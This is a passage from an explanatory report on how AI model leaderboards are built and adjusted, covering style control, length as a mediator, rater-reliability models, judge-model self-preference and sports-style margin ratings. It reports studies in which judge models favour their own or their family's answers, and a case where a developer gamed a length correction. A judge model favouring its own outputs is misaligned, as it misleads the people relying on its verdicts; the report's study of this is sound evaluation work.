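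Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full fit, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after one message and by 3.1% when the user voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Formatting may help most when a voter has little else to judge by. But users decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or may already have seen problems in the first answers.

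Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more ranks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and Mistral Large fell 33. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34. Yet the extra features barely improved the fitted model's predictions, which were correct in 63.5% of battles with formatting alone and 64.2% with everything included. When many models have similar ratings, a small change in the formula can move a model many places.

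The confidence intervals treat every vote as independent. Compar:IA's data has no user identifiers, so the researchers could not check whether a few frequent voters who like bold text strongly influenced the results. Resampling whole weeks of votes instead of single votes gave similar intervals for bold text and vocabulary variety.

### Comparison with external benchmarks

On Compar:IA's public leaderboard, style control is on by default. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. This shift doesn't by itself show that the adjustment works, because that conclusion assumes GPT-5.3 is the stronger model. Other results fit the conclusion less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro both with and without the adjustment, although Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines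 the results of many benchmarks.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested this more systematically by comparing three Compar:IA rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The figures below are rank correlations, so a higher figure means closer agreement with the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
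| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The correlations should rise if adjustment brings ratings closer to capability. Adjusting for formatting lowered all seven, and adjusting for everything lowered six, but none of these changes is statistically significant. On the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the change after adjusting for formatting runs from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven falls are also far from independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows and a model that is good at one benchmark is often good at others.

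The comparison would matter most for GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the public leaderboard, but neither is among the models matched to the Epoch index. The benchmarks mostly test science, mathematics and programming, while Compar:IA's users also ask for advice, summaries and letters in French.

Even a clear fall in the correlations would not prove that adjustment makes the ratings worse. On Compar:IA, models with higher unadjusted ratings tend to use more formatting (the correlation is 0.60). Suppose the companies that build the strongest models also train them to use a lot of bold text, and voters favour bold text regardless of the quality of the answer. The voters' bias would then push strong models up the ranking and improve its agreement with benchmarks. Removing the bias would make the ratings fairer but lower their correlation with benchmarks.

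As a second check, the researchers compared their rankings with Arena's. Controlling for formatting raised the correlation in all four comparisons, by at most 0.072, but none of the increases was significant either. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that adjusted rankings measure capability better, but it is too small to rule this out.

### Whether style sways votes

Many descriptions of style control go beyond this evidence. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang expected the adjusted ratings to be "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability", and Scale AI wants its rankings to reflect "underlying capabilities". Adjusted ratings would reflect capability better only if style sways votes, style is not part of what makes an answer good, and the adjustment removes only style.

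The link between style and votes is strong, but most of the evidence is correlational. On Scale AI's leaderboard, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The longer answers may have won because they were more useful. The Compar:IA estimates adjust for lasting differences between models, but a model might use more bold text on the questions it answers best.

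Experiments provide better evidence. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which suggests that presentation can outweigh accuracy. But a very short answer also leaves things out, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of content. The AlpacaEval test that prompted models to be concise or detailed has the same problem, and its votes came from a judge model rather than people.

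Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that leaderboards run a cleaner experiment, showing different voters the same answer with and without its bold text, headings and lists. Presentation probably sways some votes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many yet.

### Whether style is part of quality

Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they read. The participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between chatbots, but formatting that makes an answer easier to follow arguably makes it better.

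Voters also seem to reward formatting only for some types of request. On Compar:IA, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% for programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing requests. Bold text helped with explanations and advice, but there was no sign that it helped with translations. These differences depend on how the researchers sorted requests into types, which they did with a rough keyword method.

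Whether formatting counts as part of a model's capability depends on the stated task. Clear layout is part of explaining a medical letter well to a worried patient, but it is irrelevant to finding the right dose. No single rule about formatting therefore suits a leaderboard that mixes both kinds of request.

A model can also do things it doesn't do by default. A user who wants headings can ask for them, and a developer can request them in the system prompt. If B loses to A only because it uses plain text unless told otherwise, the loss is weak evidence about B's ability. Scale AI found that o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models, often sent answers without formatting when accessed through OpenAI's programming interface. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. The missing formatting looks much like a setup advantage for o3's rivals, and the case for adjustment is strong.

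### Confounders, mediators and the problem of length

Length is harder to deal with than bold formatting. An evaluator can remove the bold without changing any words, but can't halve an answer without changing its content. A longer answer may include a warning, an exception or a worked example that the shorter one lacks.

When statisticians study whether one thing affects another, they distinguish confounders from mediators. A confounder influences both things. Hot weather, for example, increases both ice cream sales and drownings, so they rise together even though neither causes the other. Adjusting for the weather removes this false connection. A mediator is a step on the path from cause to effect. For example, exercise may lower blood pressure partly by reducing weight, so a researcher who compares only people of equal weight will miss that part of the benefit.

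Length is a mediator between the model and the vote, because the model determines the length of its answer, which may then influence the voter. Length can't be a confounder here, because it doesn't affect which model Arena assigns to the battle. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call it a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it an "undesirable mediator". Dubois and colleagues' term is more accurate, and it makes clear that treating the path through length as undesirable is a value judgement.

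A confounder does appear when the analyst tries to estimate the effect of length itself. Completeness makes an answer both longer and better, so the length coefficient includes some of the value of completeness. Let γ be the effect of one unit of length on its own, and c the value of the useful content that usually comes with it. If the equation has no term for completeness, the fit estimates:

length coefficient = γ + c

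If A's answers are one unit longer than its rivals', A's unadjusted rating is too high by γ, because voters reward the length itself. The adjustment subtracts γ + c, which leaves the rating too low by c. The table shows two cases with the same estimated coefficient.

| | Votes mostly reward length | Votes mostly reward content |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of length itself (γ) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of the content that comes with it (c) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
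| Estimated length coefficient | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error in A's unadjusted rating | 52 Elo points too high | 17 points too high |
| Error in A's adjusted rating | 17 points too low | 52 points too low |

The adjusted rating is closer to the truth only if γ is larger than c. No number of votes can separate γ from c, because votes determine only their sum. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

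Some evidence suggests that c is not negligible. In the Compar:IA data, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by only 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones seldom do, but it would also happen if voters disliked answers below a certain length.

Loading time raises the same difficulty. Scale AI's voters tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second place to seventh after an adjustment for loading time alone. But the reasoning causes the longer wait, so the adjustment may also remove any improvement the reasoning produced.

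Adjustment can also go wrong when the data contains few useful comparisons. AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so it needs both long and short answers from that model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the benchmark doesn't check for this. Dubois and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit the correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The judge gave this version a win rate of 3.7%, but a simple length correction attributed the losses to length and raised the rate to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

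### Publishing both rankings

The best argument for adjustment is that, if length wins votes, a developer can climb a leaderboard by training a model to write more without making it more useful. On AlpacaEval, length control lowered scores most among open models that their developers had trained on preference judgements, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 entry on Arena raised a similar concern about human votes in 2025. Style control makes this strategy less effective, even if the adjusted ratings are not exactly right.

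However, voters choose between whole answers, which are what users will receive. An adjusted rating estimates how models would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting, although most of the answers compared did not. The adjustment may penalise a model for being thorough, and its result depends on which features the evaluator counts as style. For example, an evaluator might count emotional tone as style, but Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go together with a better answer.

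Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the unadjusted ranking beside adjusted ones, with the features chosen in advance so that nobody can select them to get a convenient result. Arena already publishes both versions for text, vision, search and documents. The unadjusted ranking is more relevant to a company whose customers will read a chatbot's answers as the model writes them. The adjusted one may be more useful to a developer who will set the length and format. If a model ranks similarly in both, the choice hardly matters. For a model like GPT-5.3, which was 47th in one Compar:IA ranking and first in the other, a buyer would do better to read some of its answers to their own questions.

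## Differences among voters and judge models

Two people shown the same pair of answers can vote differently. One may have clicked without reading, or may favour a company's models whatever they write. Or both may have read carefully but want different things, such as brevity or detail. These causes of disagreement affect the ratings in different ways. An unreliable rater, whether a person or a judge model, makes random errors, while a biased rater makes errors that consistently help the same side. A rater with different tastes may not be making errors.

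### Random votes, biased votes and mixed tastes

Suppose careful voters choose model A over model B 75% of the time, which is a lead of 191 Elo points. If 20% of all votes are random coin flips, A's win rate becomes:

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%

A now appears to lead by only 147 points. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between ratings, especially large ones.

| True gap (Elo points) | True win rate | Win rate with 20% random votes | Apparent gap |
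|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 55.7% | 40 |
| 191 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 147 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 82.7% | 272 |

In a direct comparison, the measured gap cannot exceed 382 points, because even a model that won every careful vote would win only 90% of all votes. If the random votes are spread evenly, the models stay in the same order, but the evaluator needs about 56% more votes to separate two close models. Extra votes also don't correct the measured gap. They narrow the confidence interval around 147 points, rather than the 191 points that careful votes alone would show.

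Bias can change how models rank. If the same 20% of voters always chose A instead of tossing a coin, A would win 60% of its battles against an equally good model and appear 70 points stronger.

A leaderboard averages votes, so it can hide strong, opposing preferences. Suppose 60% of users choose A nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times in ten. A wins 58% of the votes and leads by 56 points. That small gap makes the choice look unimportant, even though each group prefers its favourite by 382 points.

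Very different populations of users can produce identical ratings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, rankings vary more, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In both, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pairing, so the Bradley-Terry ratings are the same. If users try only the three top-rated models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of users in the first will try only the three models they like least.

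Haghtalab and colleagues also simulated users whose preferences followed Arena's rankings for 20 prompt categories. In some settings, the top five models by Bradley-Terry score left out a model that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred to all five.

How much real voters differ is harder to establish. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Ratings fitted separately for each language showed much wider gaps between models than the global ranking did, which suggests that people who use the same language agree more with each other than with users in general. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages. But some groups may have had as few as 50 votes, and ratings of dozens of models based on so few votes can reflect luck as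 much as taste. The researchers also tested the rankings' predictions on the same votes used to fit them, rather than on new votes.

They report that 72% of decisive votes were cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. This is weak evidence that voters' tastes differ, because the same share would cancel among voters with identical tastes if the stronger model typically won 64% of the time.

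Rankings for individual users have a similar problem. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the global ranking with separate rankings for 115 active Arena users and found an average correlation of 0.04 when it used Bradley-Terry ratings and 0.43 when it used online Elo ratings. Both methods used the same users' votes, so differences in taste can't explain the gap between the two figures. A Bradley-Terry fit to one person's votes is probably very noisy, which would lower the correlation even if everyone had the same tastes.

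### Estimating each rater's reliability

If the evaluator knows who cast each vote, a rating model can estimate the raters' reliability together with the models' strengths. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater r a quality q_r between 0 and 1:

P(r chooses A) = q_r × P(A beats B) + (1 − q_r) × 0.5

Here P(A beats B) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. When q is 0.8, the formula gives the coin-flip calculation above, and a successful fit recovers the true 75% win rate from the observed 70%.

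The method starts with provisional strengths and qualities, then calculates the probability that each vote was a real judgement rather than a random one. For example, if a rater has a quality of 0.8 and A should win 75% of the time, the probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, for a vote for A and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, for a vote for B. These probabilities become weights, so a surprising vote counts for less. The rater's new quality is roughly the average weight of their votes. The method then refits the strengths with the weighted votes and repeats these steps until the estimates stabilise. It is Bayesian because it also includes prior expectations about strengths and qualities, which prevent extreme estimates for raters with few votes.

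Aczel and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of language models and image compression programs. They resampled the raters thousands of times and checked how often each method's top item matched the top item in a reference ranking.

| Data | Bayesian Bradley-Terry without rater quality | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (language models) | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 99.9% |
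| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 61.4% |

The screened raters had passed checks of their eyesight and displays. Among unscreened raters, the improvement in first place was large, but the rank correlation for the whole list rose only from 0.837 to 0.843. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of ranking and paid for the image study.

Judge models rarely vote at random, but some are much worse than others at telling similar answers apart. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, therefore give each judge k a sensitivity, here written d_k:

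log-odds(judge k chooses A) = d_k × (s_A − s_B)

If A leads B by 191 Elo points, a judge with a sensitivity of 1 chooses A 75% of the time. A sensitivity of 2 raises that to 90%, and a sensitivity of 0.5 lowers it to 63%. When the gap is large enough, even an insensitive judge can be right almost always, unlike a rater who sometimes tosses a coin.

The researchers tested this model on three public datasets and a new one, in which 18 judges compared 45 models. For 20 early models from Chatbot Arena, allowing ten judges to differ in sensitivity raised the correlation with the human-vote ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, with a strength of 0.728 against 0.725 for Claude-v1 in second place. Each figure had a margin of error of about 0.21, so it is unclear which of the two was stronger.

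In another test, Xu and colleagues used six weaker judges and two stronger ones, with estimated sensitivities ranging from 0.05 to 3.5 across the eight. The judge-aware fit had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary fit. The reference was the judge-aware method's own ranking from the full data, which gave that method an advantage.

### When the minority is right

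These methods measure agreement with the fitted ranking, which may itself be wrong. Xu and colleagues state that their sensitivity parameter does not measure objective correctness. In Aczel and colleagues' unscreened data, raters' estimated quality correlated at 0.72 with how often they agreed with the final ranking.

An honest minority can therefore look unreliable. Suppose 75% of raters choose A three times out of four, while the other 25%, all experts, choose B three times out of four. A wins 62.5% of the votes, a lead of 89 Elo points. In the coin-flip model, the best-fitting quality for the experts is zero, because any higher value would imply that they favour A. Their votes then have no effect on the estimated lead. If the majority is treated as fully reliable, A's lead grows to 191 points.

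Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, estimate a sensitivity for each human voter and propose warning or excluding voters who fall below a threshold. They also suggest that platforms could reward voters in proportion to their estimated sensitivity. The method assumes that most voters label responsibly. Even if that is true, a voter who disagrees with the majority may be just as responsible, and rewarding agreement gives voters a reason to guess the majority's choice.

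A voter who clicks at random should agree with the final ranking about half the time. One who agrees much less often is probably not guessing, and may have different tastes or have misunderstood the task. To investigate, an evaluator can show the voter the same pair again. A guesser will change their vote half the time, while someone with steady tastes usually won't. Questions with known answers and eyesight checks also test voters without comparing them to the majority.

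Another approach is to include differences in taste in the rating model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, extend the judge-aware equation:

log-odds(judge k chooses A) = d_k × (s_A − s_B) + (t_kA − t_kB)

Here t_kA is how much more judge k likes A than the consensus predicts. The fit assumes that a few shared patterns, such as expertise in coding, explain most of these differences, so it doesn't have to estimate every judge's tastes separately.

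In their example, one coding expert and two general judges compare two answers. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. The expert chooses A 62% of the time, and the general judges choose it 15% of the time. Pooling their votes gives A a win rate of 31%, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first. Adding the taste terms to the fit shows both the panel's preference for B and the expert's preference for A, but the evaluator still has to know which judge is the expert.

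Yu and colleagues also simulated six judges who were reliable in mathematics and three who were reliable in coding. Their method recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for a model with sensitivities alone and none for ordinary Bradley-Terry. But when they added a biased source with about as many votes as all the original judges combined, the correlation between the method's ranking and the original one fell to 0.17 on Chatbot Arena data and to −0.33 on another dataset.

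All these methods need many votes from each identified rater. The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used does not identify voters, and neither does Compar:IA's. The methods suit panels of judge models better, because the evaluator knows which judge gave each verdict and can collect more from each. But judges may share a bias. If most of a panel favours long answers, a judge that ignores length may receive a low sensitivity estimate. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work.

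### How often judge models agree with people

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared recent judge models with Arena votes on English prompts, using the 20 models with the most battles. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, with Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash highest. If every vote named a winner and each side won equally often, a kappa of 0.17 would mean judge and voter agreed 58.5% of the time.

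People did little better. When the researchers labelled 200 prompts themselves, in English and French, their kappa with the original voters was about 0.2. Many of the models were close in strength, and even a perfect judge can't predict a vote that could easily have gone either way.

Rankings can agree more closely than single verdicts because random disagreements cancel out. The general-purpose judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.67 to 0.78. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only 20 models. The 95% interval for Qwen3.5 27B, for example, runs from 0.28 to 0.87.

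### Self-preference and better answers

A judge model that chooses its own answer may be favouring itself, or may have written the better answer. If model A judges its own battles, the equation is:

log-odds(A chooses its own answer) = s_A − s_B + f

Here f is A's self-preference. If A is the only judge, f appears in all of A's battles, and collecting more verdicts cannot separate it from s_A. Some early studies treated a judge's higher scores for its own answers as evidence of bias, which would make any judge that really was the best model look biased.

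One solution is an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement of each answer from the judge's own score. With numerical scores, however, a judge that marks everyone generously would also seem to favour itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore fitted this equation:

judge's score = judge's leniency + b × human score + self-preference + family preference

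The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from its maker's other models. The factor b measures how closely the judge's scores follow human ones. The full equation also adjusts for the quality being scored, such as completeness or helpfulness. Trained annotators scored 5,364 answers from nine models, which also acted as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

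Even with an outside standard, a judge's mistakes can look like self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and may therefore choose its own wrong answer without favoring it as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with a similarly poor one from another model. On reading-comprehension questions that Llama 4 Scout had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer an average probability of 35.3% of being the better one, compared with 28.8% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 6.5-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

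Across 37,448 evaluations, this control removed on average about 90% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods, but the results varied widely between judges. Self-preference disappeared or became negative in 44% of the experiments, while on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the largest Qwen2.5 model still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points. That estimate comes from only 50 questions, though it is statistically significant.

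Evaluators can also keep the answers fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four families, showing each pair in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgements. A judge's support for a family is the average share of a comparison that the judge awards to it, with half a point for a tie or for a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped.

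| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference (points) | Own judge's support for it minus support for other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column mixes answer quality with favouritism. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The family preference column compares different judges' ratings of the same answers and shows the same 7.6-point preference in both judges. On average, a judge from the same family raised a model's log-odds of winning by 0.27, or 47 Elo points.

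The other judges might still have missed merit in those answers. Awuni and colleagues checked this by adjusting for human verdicts on a sample of pairs, which did not reduce the effect. But the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so the check was imprecise. Familiarity may explain part of the preference, since judges found text from their own model family easier to predict. Adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%, although a judge might also find an answer predictable because it is good.

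These families date from 2024, and evidence on newer judges is mixed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge agents' explanations of how parts of neural networks work. Both judges scored the Gemini agent above the GPT agent. For description quality, its lead on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.12 with the GPT judge and 0.09 with the Gemini judge. For task accuracy, the leads were 0.12 and 0.23. Only the accuracy result is what we would expect if each judge favoured its own family. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures models' personality traits, replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude judge slightly lowered the Gemini models' measured values and raised those of the Claude models.

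Telling a judge model who wrote an answer can bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when they hid authorship on a task designed to keep writing style and quality out of the comparison. When they added labels, judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it.

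An evaluator should therefore hide the models' names and, where possible, use judges from families that are not in the comparison. If every available judge is related to a competitor, the panel can include equal numbers from each family, but the judges' preferences for their own families cancel out only if they are equally strong. In Awuni and colleagues' data, these preferences ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

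## Using the size of a win

A Bradley-Terry fit gives a football team the same credit for winning by one point as for winning by forty. The margin of victory carries more information about how far apart the two sides are. Sports statisticians have used it for decades, and some evaluators of AI models now ask for verdicts such as "much better" as well as "better".

### Point spreads in American football

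For each NFL game, bookmakers set a point spread, the number of points by which they expect the favourite to win. *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game* (Stern, 1991) compared spreads with actual margins over three seasons in the 1980s. The differences closely followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation just under 14 points. The spreads were right on average, but they were off by 14 points or more in about three games in ten.

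With Stern's exact figure of 13.86 points, the chance that a favourite wins is:

P(a p-point favourite wins) = Φ(p / 13.86)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A 3-point favourite wins about 59% of the time and a 7-point favourite about 69%. The pattern has held in later analyses. Paine, in *How Unexpected Was Cleveland’s Shellacking Of Cincinnati?*, repeated the analysis on games from 1978 to 2012 and got a standard deviation of 13.45, and Everson (2007) got 13.15 for 768 games between 2004 and 2006.

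### From the margin back to the better team

Someone who has seen only the final score faces the reverse problem of judging whether the winner is the better team. The answer depends on how much teams differ. *Does NFL Spread Betting Obey the Efficient Market Hypothesis?* (Harkins, 2013) reports that spreads had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over 8,174 games, compared with 14.6 for the actual margins. So before a game between two unknown teams, 6 points is a reasonable standard deviation for the true difference between them, ignoring home advantage.

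Skill accounts for 36/(36 + 192), or 0.16, of the variance in a single margin, so the formula for regression to the mean gives 16% of the margin as the best estimate of the true difference. That estimate has a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

| Winning margin | Best estimate of the true difference | Chance that the winner is the better team |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.5 points | 53% |
| 7 points | 1.1 points | 58% |
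| 14 points | 2.2 points | 66% |
| 28 points | 4.4 points | 79% |
| 42 points | 6.6 points | 89% |

Under the same assumptions, a person who knows only that a team won should be 63% confident that it is the better team. Learning that the margin was 7 points should lower that confidence to 58%. Only a margin above about 12 points should raise it above 63%.

Even a big win may not outweigh good existing evidence about the teams. In 2014 the Cincinnati Bengals were 8.5-point favourites against the Cleveland Browns and lost 24–3. Paine put the chance of a result like that at 1.5%, but luck alone should produce about four in a 256-game regular season.

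### How many games margins save

Suppose A is slightly better than B, by δ points on average, and single-game margins are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After n games the average margin has a standard error of σ/√n. If the analyst counts only wins, A's chance of winning a game is about 0.5 + 0.399 × δ/σ, and the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√n. Dividing each lead by its standard error gives:

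using margins: δ√n / σ

using wins: 0.798 × δ√n / σ

Because of the factor of 0.798, an analyst who counts wins needs about 1.57 times as many games as one who uses margins (1/0.798²; the exact figure is π/2). For a 3-point difference in the NFL, a lead of 1.96 standard errors takes about 82 games using margins and about 130 using wins.

Using the size of each win reduces the number of games needed by more when the sides are mismatched. If A is better by one standard deviation, it wins 84% of games, and an estimate of the difference based on wins alone needs 2.3 times as many games to be as precise as one based on margins. At two standard deviations, A wins 98% of games and the factor is 7.6. The factor grows because a strong team and a much stronger one both win nearly every game, so their records are nearly the same.

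### Ratings from margins

The simplest way to turn margins into ratings is least squares, which Massey (1997), in *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams*, explains in detail. The model is:

margin of A over B = r_A − r_B + error

The analyst chooses the ratings that add up to zero and minimize the sum of the squared errors. Massey illustrates this with an invented league of four teams that have played five games.

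| Team | Results | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beast Squares | Beat Eliminators 10–6, beat Aggressors 8–6 | 2.375 |
| Linear Aggressors | Beat Eliminators 9–2, drew with Loggers 4–4, lost to Beast Squares 6–8 | 1.25 |
| Likelihood Loggers | Drew with Aggressors 4–4, lost to Eliminators 2–3 | −1.125 |
| Gaussian Eliminators | Beat Loggers 3–2, lost to Beast Squares 6–10, lost to Aggressors 2–9 | −2.5 |

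A team's rating equals its average margin plus the average rating of its opponents. The Beast Squares won by an average of 3 points against opponents with an average rating of −0.625, so their rating is 2.375. The ratings also predict that they would beat the Loggers, whom they have not played, by 3.5 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same five results would have no finite solution, because an unbeaten team's estimated strength rises without limit.

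The Eliminators rank below the Loggers despite having beaten them, because a one-point win counts for little compared with their defeats by 4 and 7. Massey also describes two drawbacks of using margins, which are that a team can raise its rating by running up the score against a weak opponent, and that it can lose rating points after winning by 20 if the model predicted a win by 30.

Massey's remedy is to make each extra point of margin count for less. One version uses the square root of the margin, with a minus sign for a loss. The gap between an 81-point win and a 36-point win (9 − 6) is then the same as the gap between a 4-point win and a 1-point loss (2 − (−1)). The extreme version counts every win as a win by one point.

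### Margins in Elo ratings

In an online rating system, the margin of a win can change how far a single game moves the ratings. The World Football Elo Ratings multiply the usual change by 1 for a one-goal win, 1.5 for two goals and 1.75 for three, and the multiplier rises by 0.125 for each additional goal. FIFA's official men's ranking ignores goal difference.

Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, built a similar system for the NFL. Paine (2015), in *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!*, reprints Silver's explanation of it. The multiplier starts as the natural logarithm of the margin plus one, so a 28-point win counts about 1.6 times as much as a 7-point win. But this alone would inflate the ratings of strong teams. In ordinary Elo, a correctly rated favourite's frequent small gains balance its rare large losses. With a multiplier the average change per game becomes:

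K × p × (1 − p) × (average multiplier when the favourite wins − average multiplier when it loses)

Here p is the favourite's chance of winning. Favourites tend to win by more than they lose by, so the term in brackets is positive and their ratings drift upwards even if the teams never change. If p is 76%, K is 20 and the average multipliers are 2.6 for the favourite's wins and 2.2 for its losses, the favourite gains about 1.5 points per game on average.

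Silver's correction shrinks the multiplier when the favourite wins and enlarges it when the underdog does:

multiplier = ln(margin + 1) × 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.001 × (winner's rating − loser's rating))

For a 200-point favourite, the second factor is 0.92 after a win and 1.1 after a loss. This cuts the drift in the example to about −0.1 points per game. A win by 20 raises the favourite's rating by 13 points or the underdog's by 51. The World Football ratings have no such correction, and Silver thought this might inflate them.

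Moreland and Superdock (2018) avoid choosing a multiplier by redefining what counts as a win. Their system keeps a separate rating for each margin. For example, a 10-point victory counts as a win in the rating for finishing more than 7 points ahead, but as a loss in the rating for finishing more than 14 points ahead.

### Why college football dropped margins

From 1998 to 2013 the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) combined polls with computer ratings, including Massey's, to decide which two college teams played for the American national title. From 2002 it required the computer ratings to ignore margins. Counting margins gives coaches a reason to keep their best players on the field after a game is already won, and officials did not want to reward coaches for humiliating weak opponents.

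This decision did not mean that margins were uninformative. Massey distinguishes ratings that reward a season's performance from ratings that predict future games, and the BCS used its ratings to give a reward. An organiser can reasonably ignore margins if using them would change how the competitors play. A public AI leaderboard partly serves both purposes, because buyers use it to predict which model will work well for them and developers treat a high place as a prize.

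### Margins between AI models

Some comparisons of models already use margins. Poker rankings count chips won, sometimes corrected for luck, instead of hands won, and a difference in scores on shared questions is also a margin. Suppose two models of similar ability have taken the same 20 benchmarks. Counting only how many benchmarks each model won treats a gap of 0.1 points like a gap of 10. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, an evaluator would need about 31 benchmarks to learn as much from that count as from the average gap over 20. The gaps have to be on comparable scales before they are averaged, since 5 points may be a lot on one benchmark and very little on another.

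For open-ended questions, a judge model can score each answer, and the difference between two scores is the margin. *WB ELO* describes how WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks, uses such scores to produce virtual head-to-head results. Scoring 50 models separately cost about $250, whereas having a judge compare every pair directly would have cost about $18,000.

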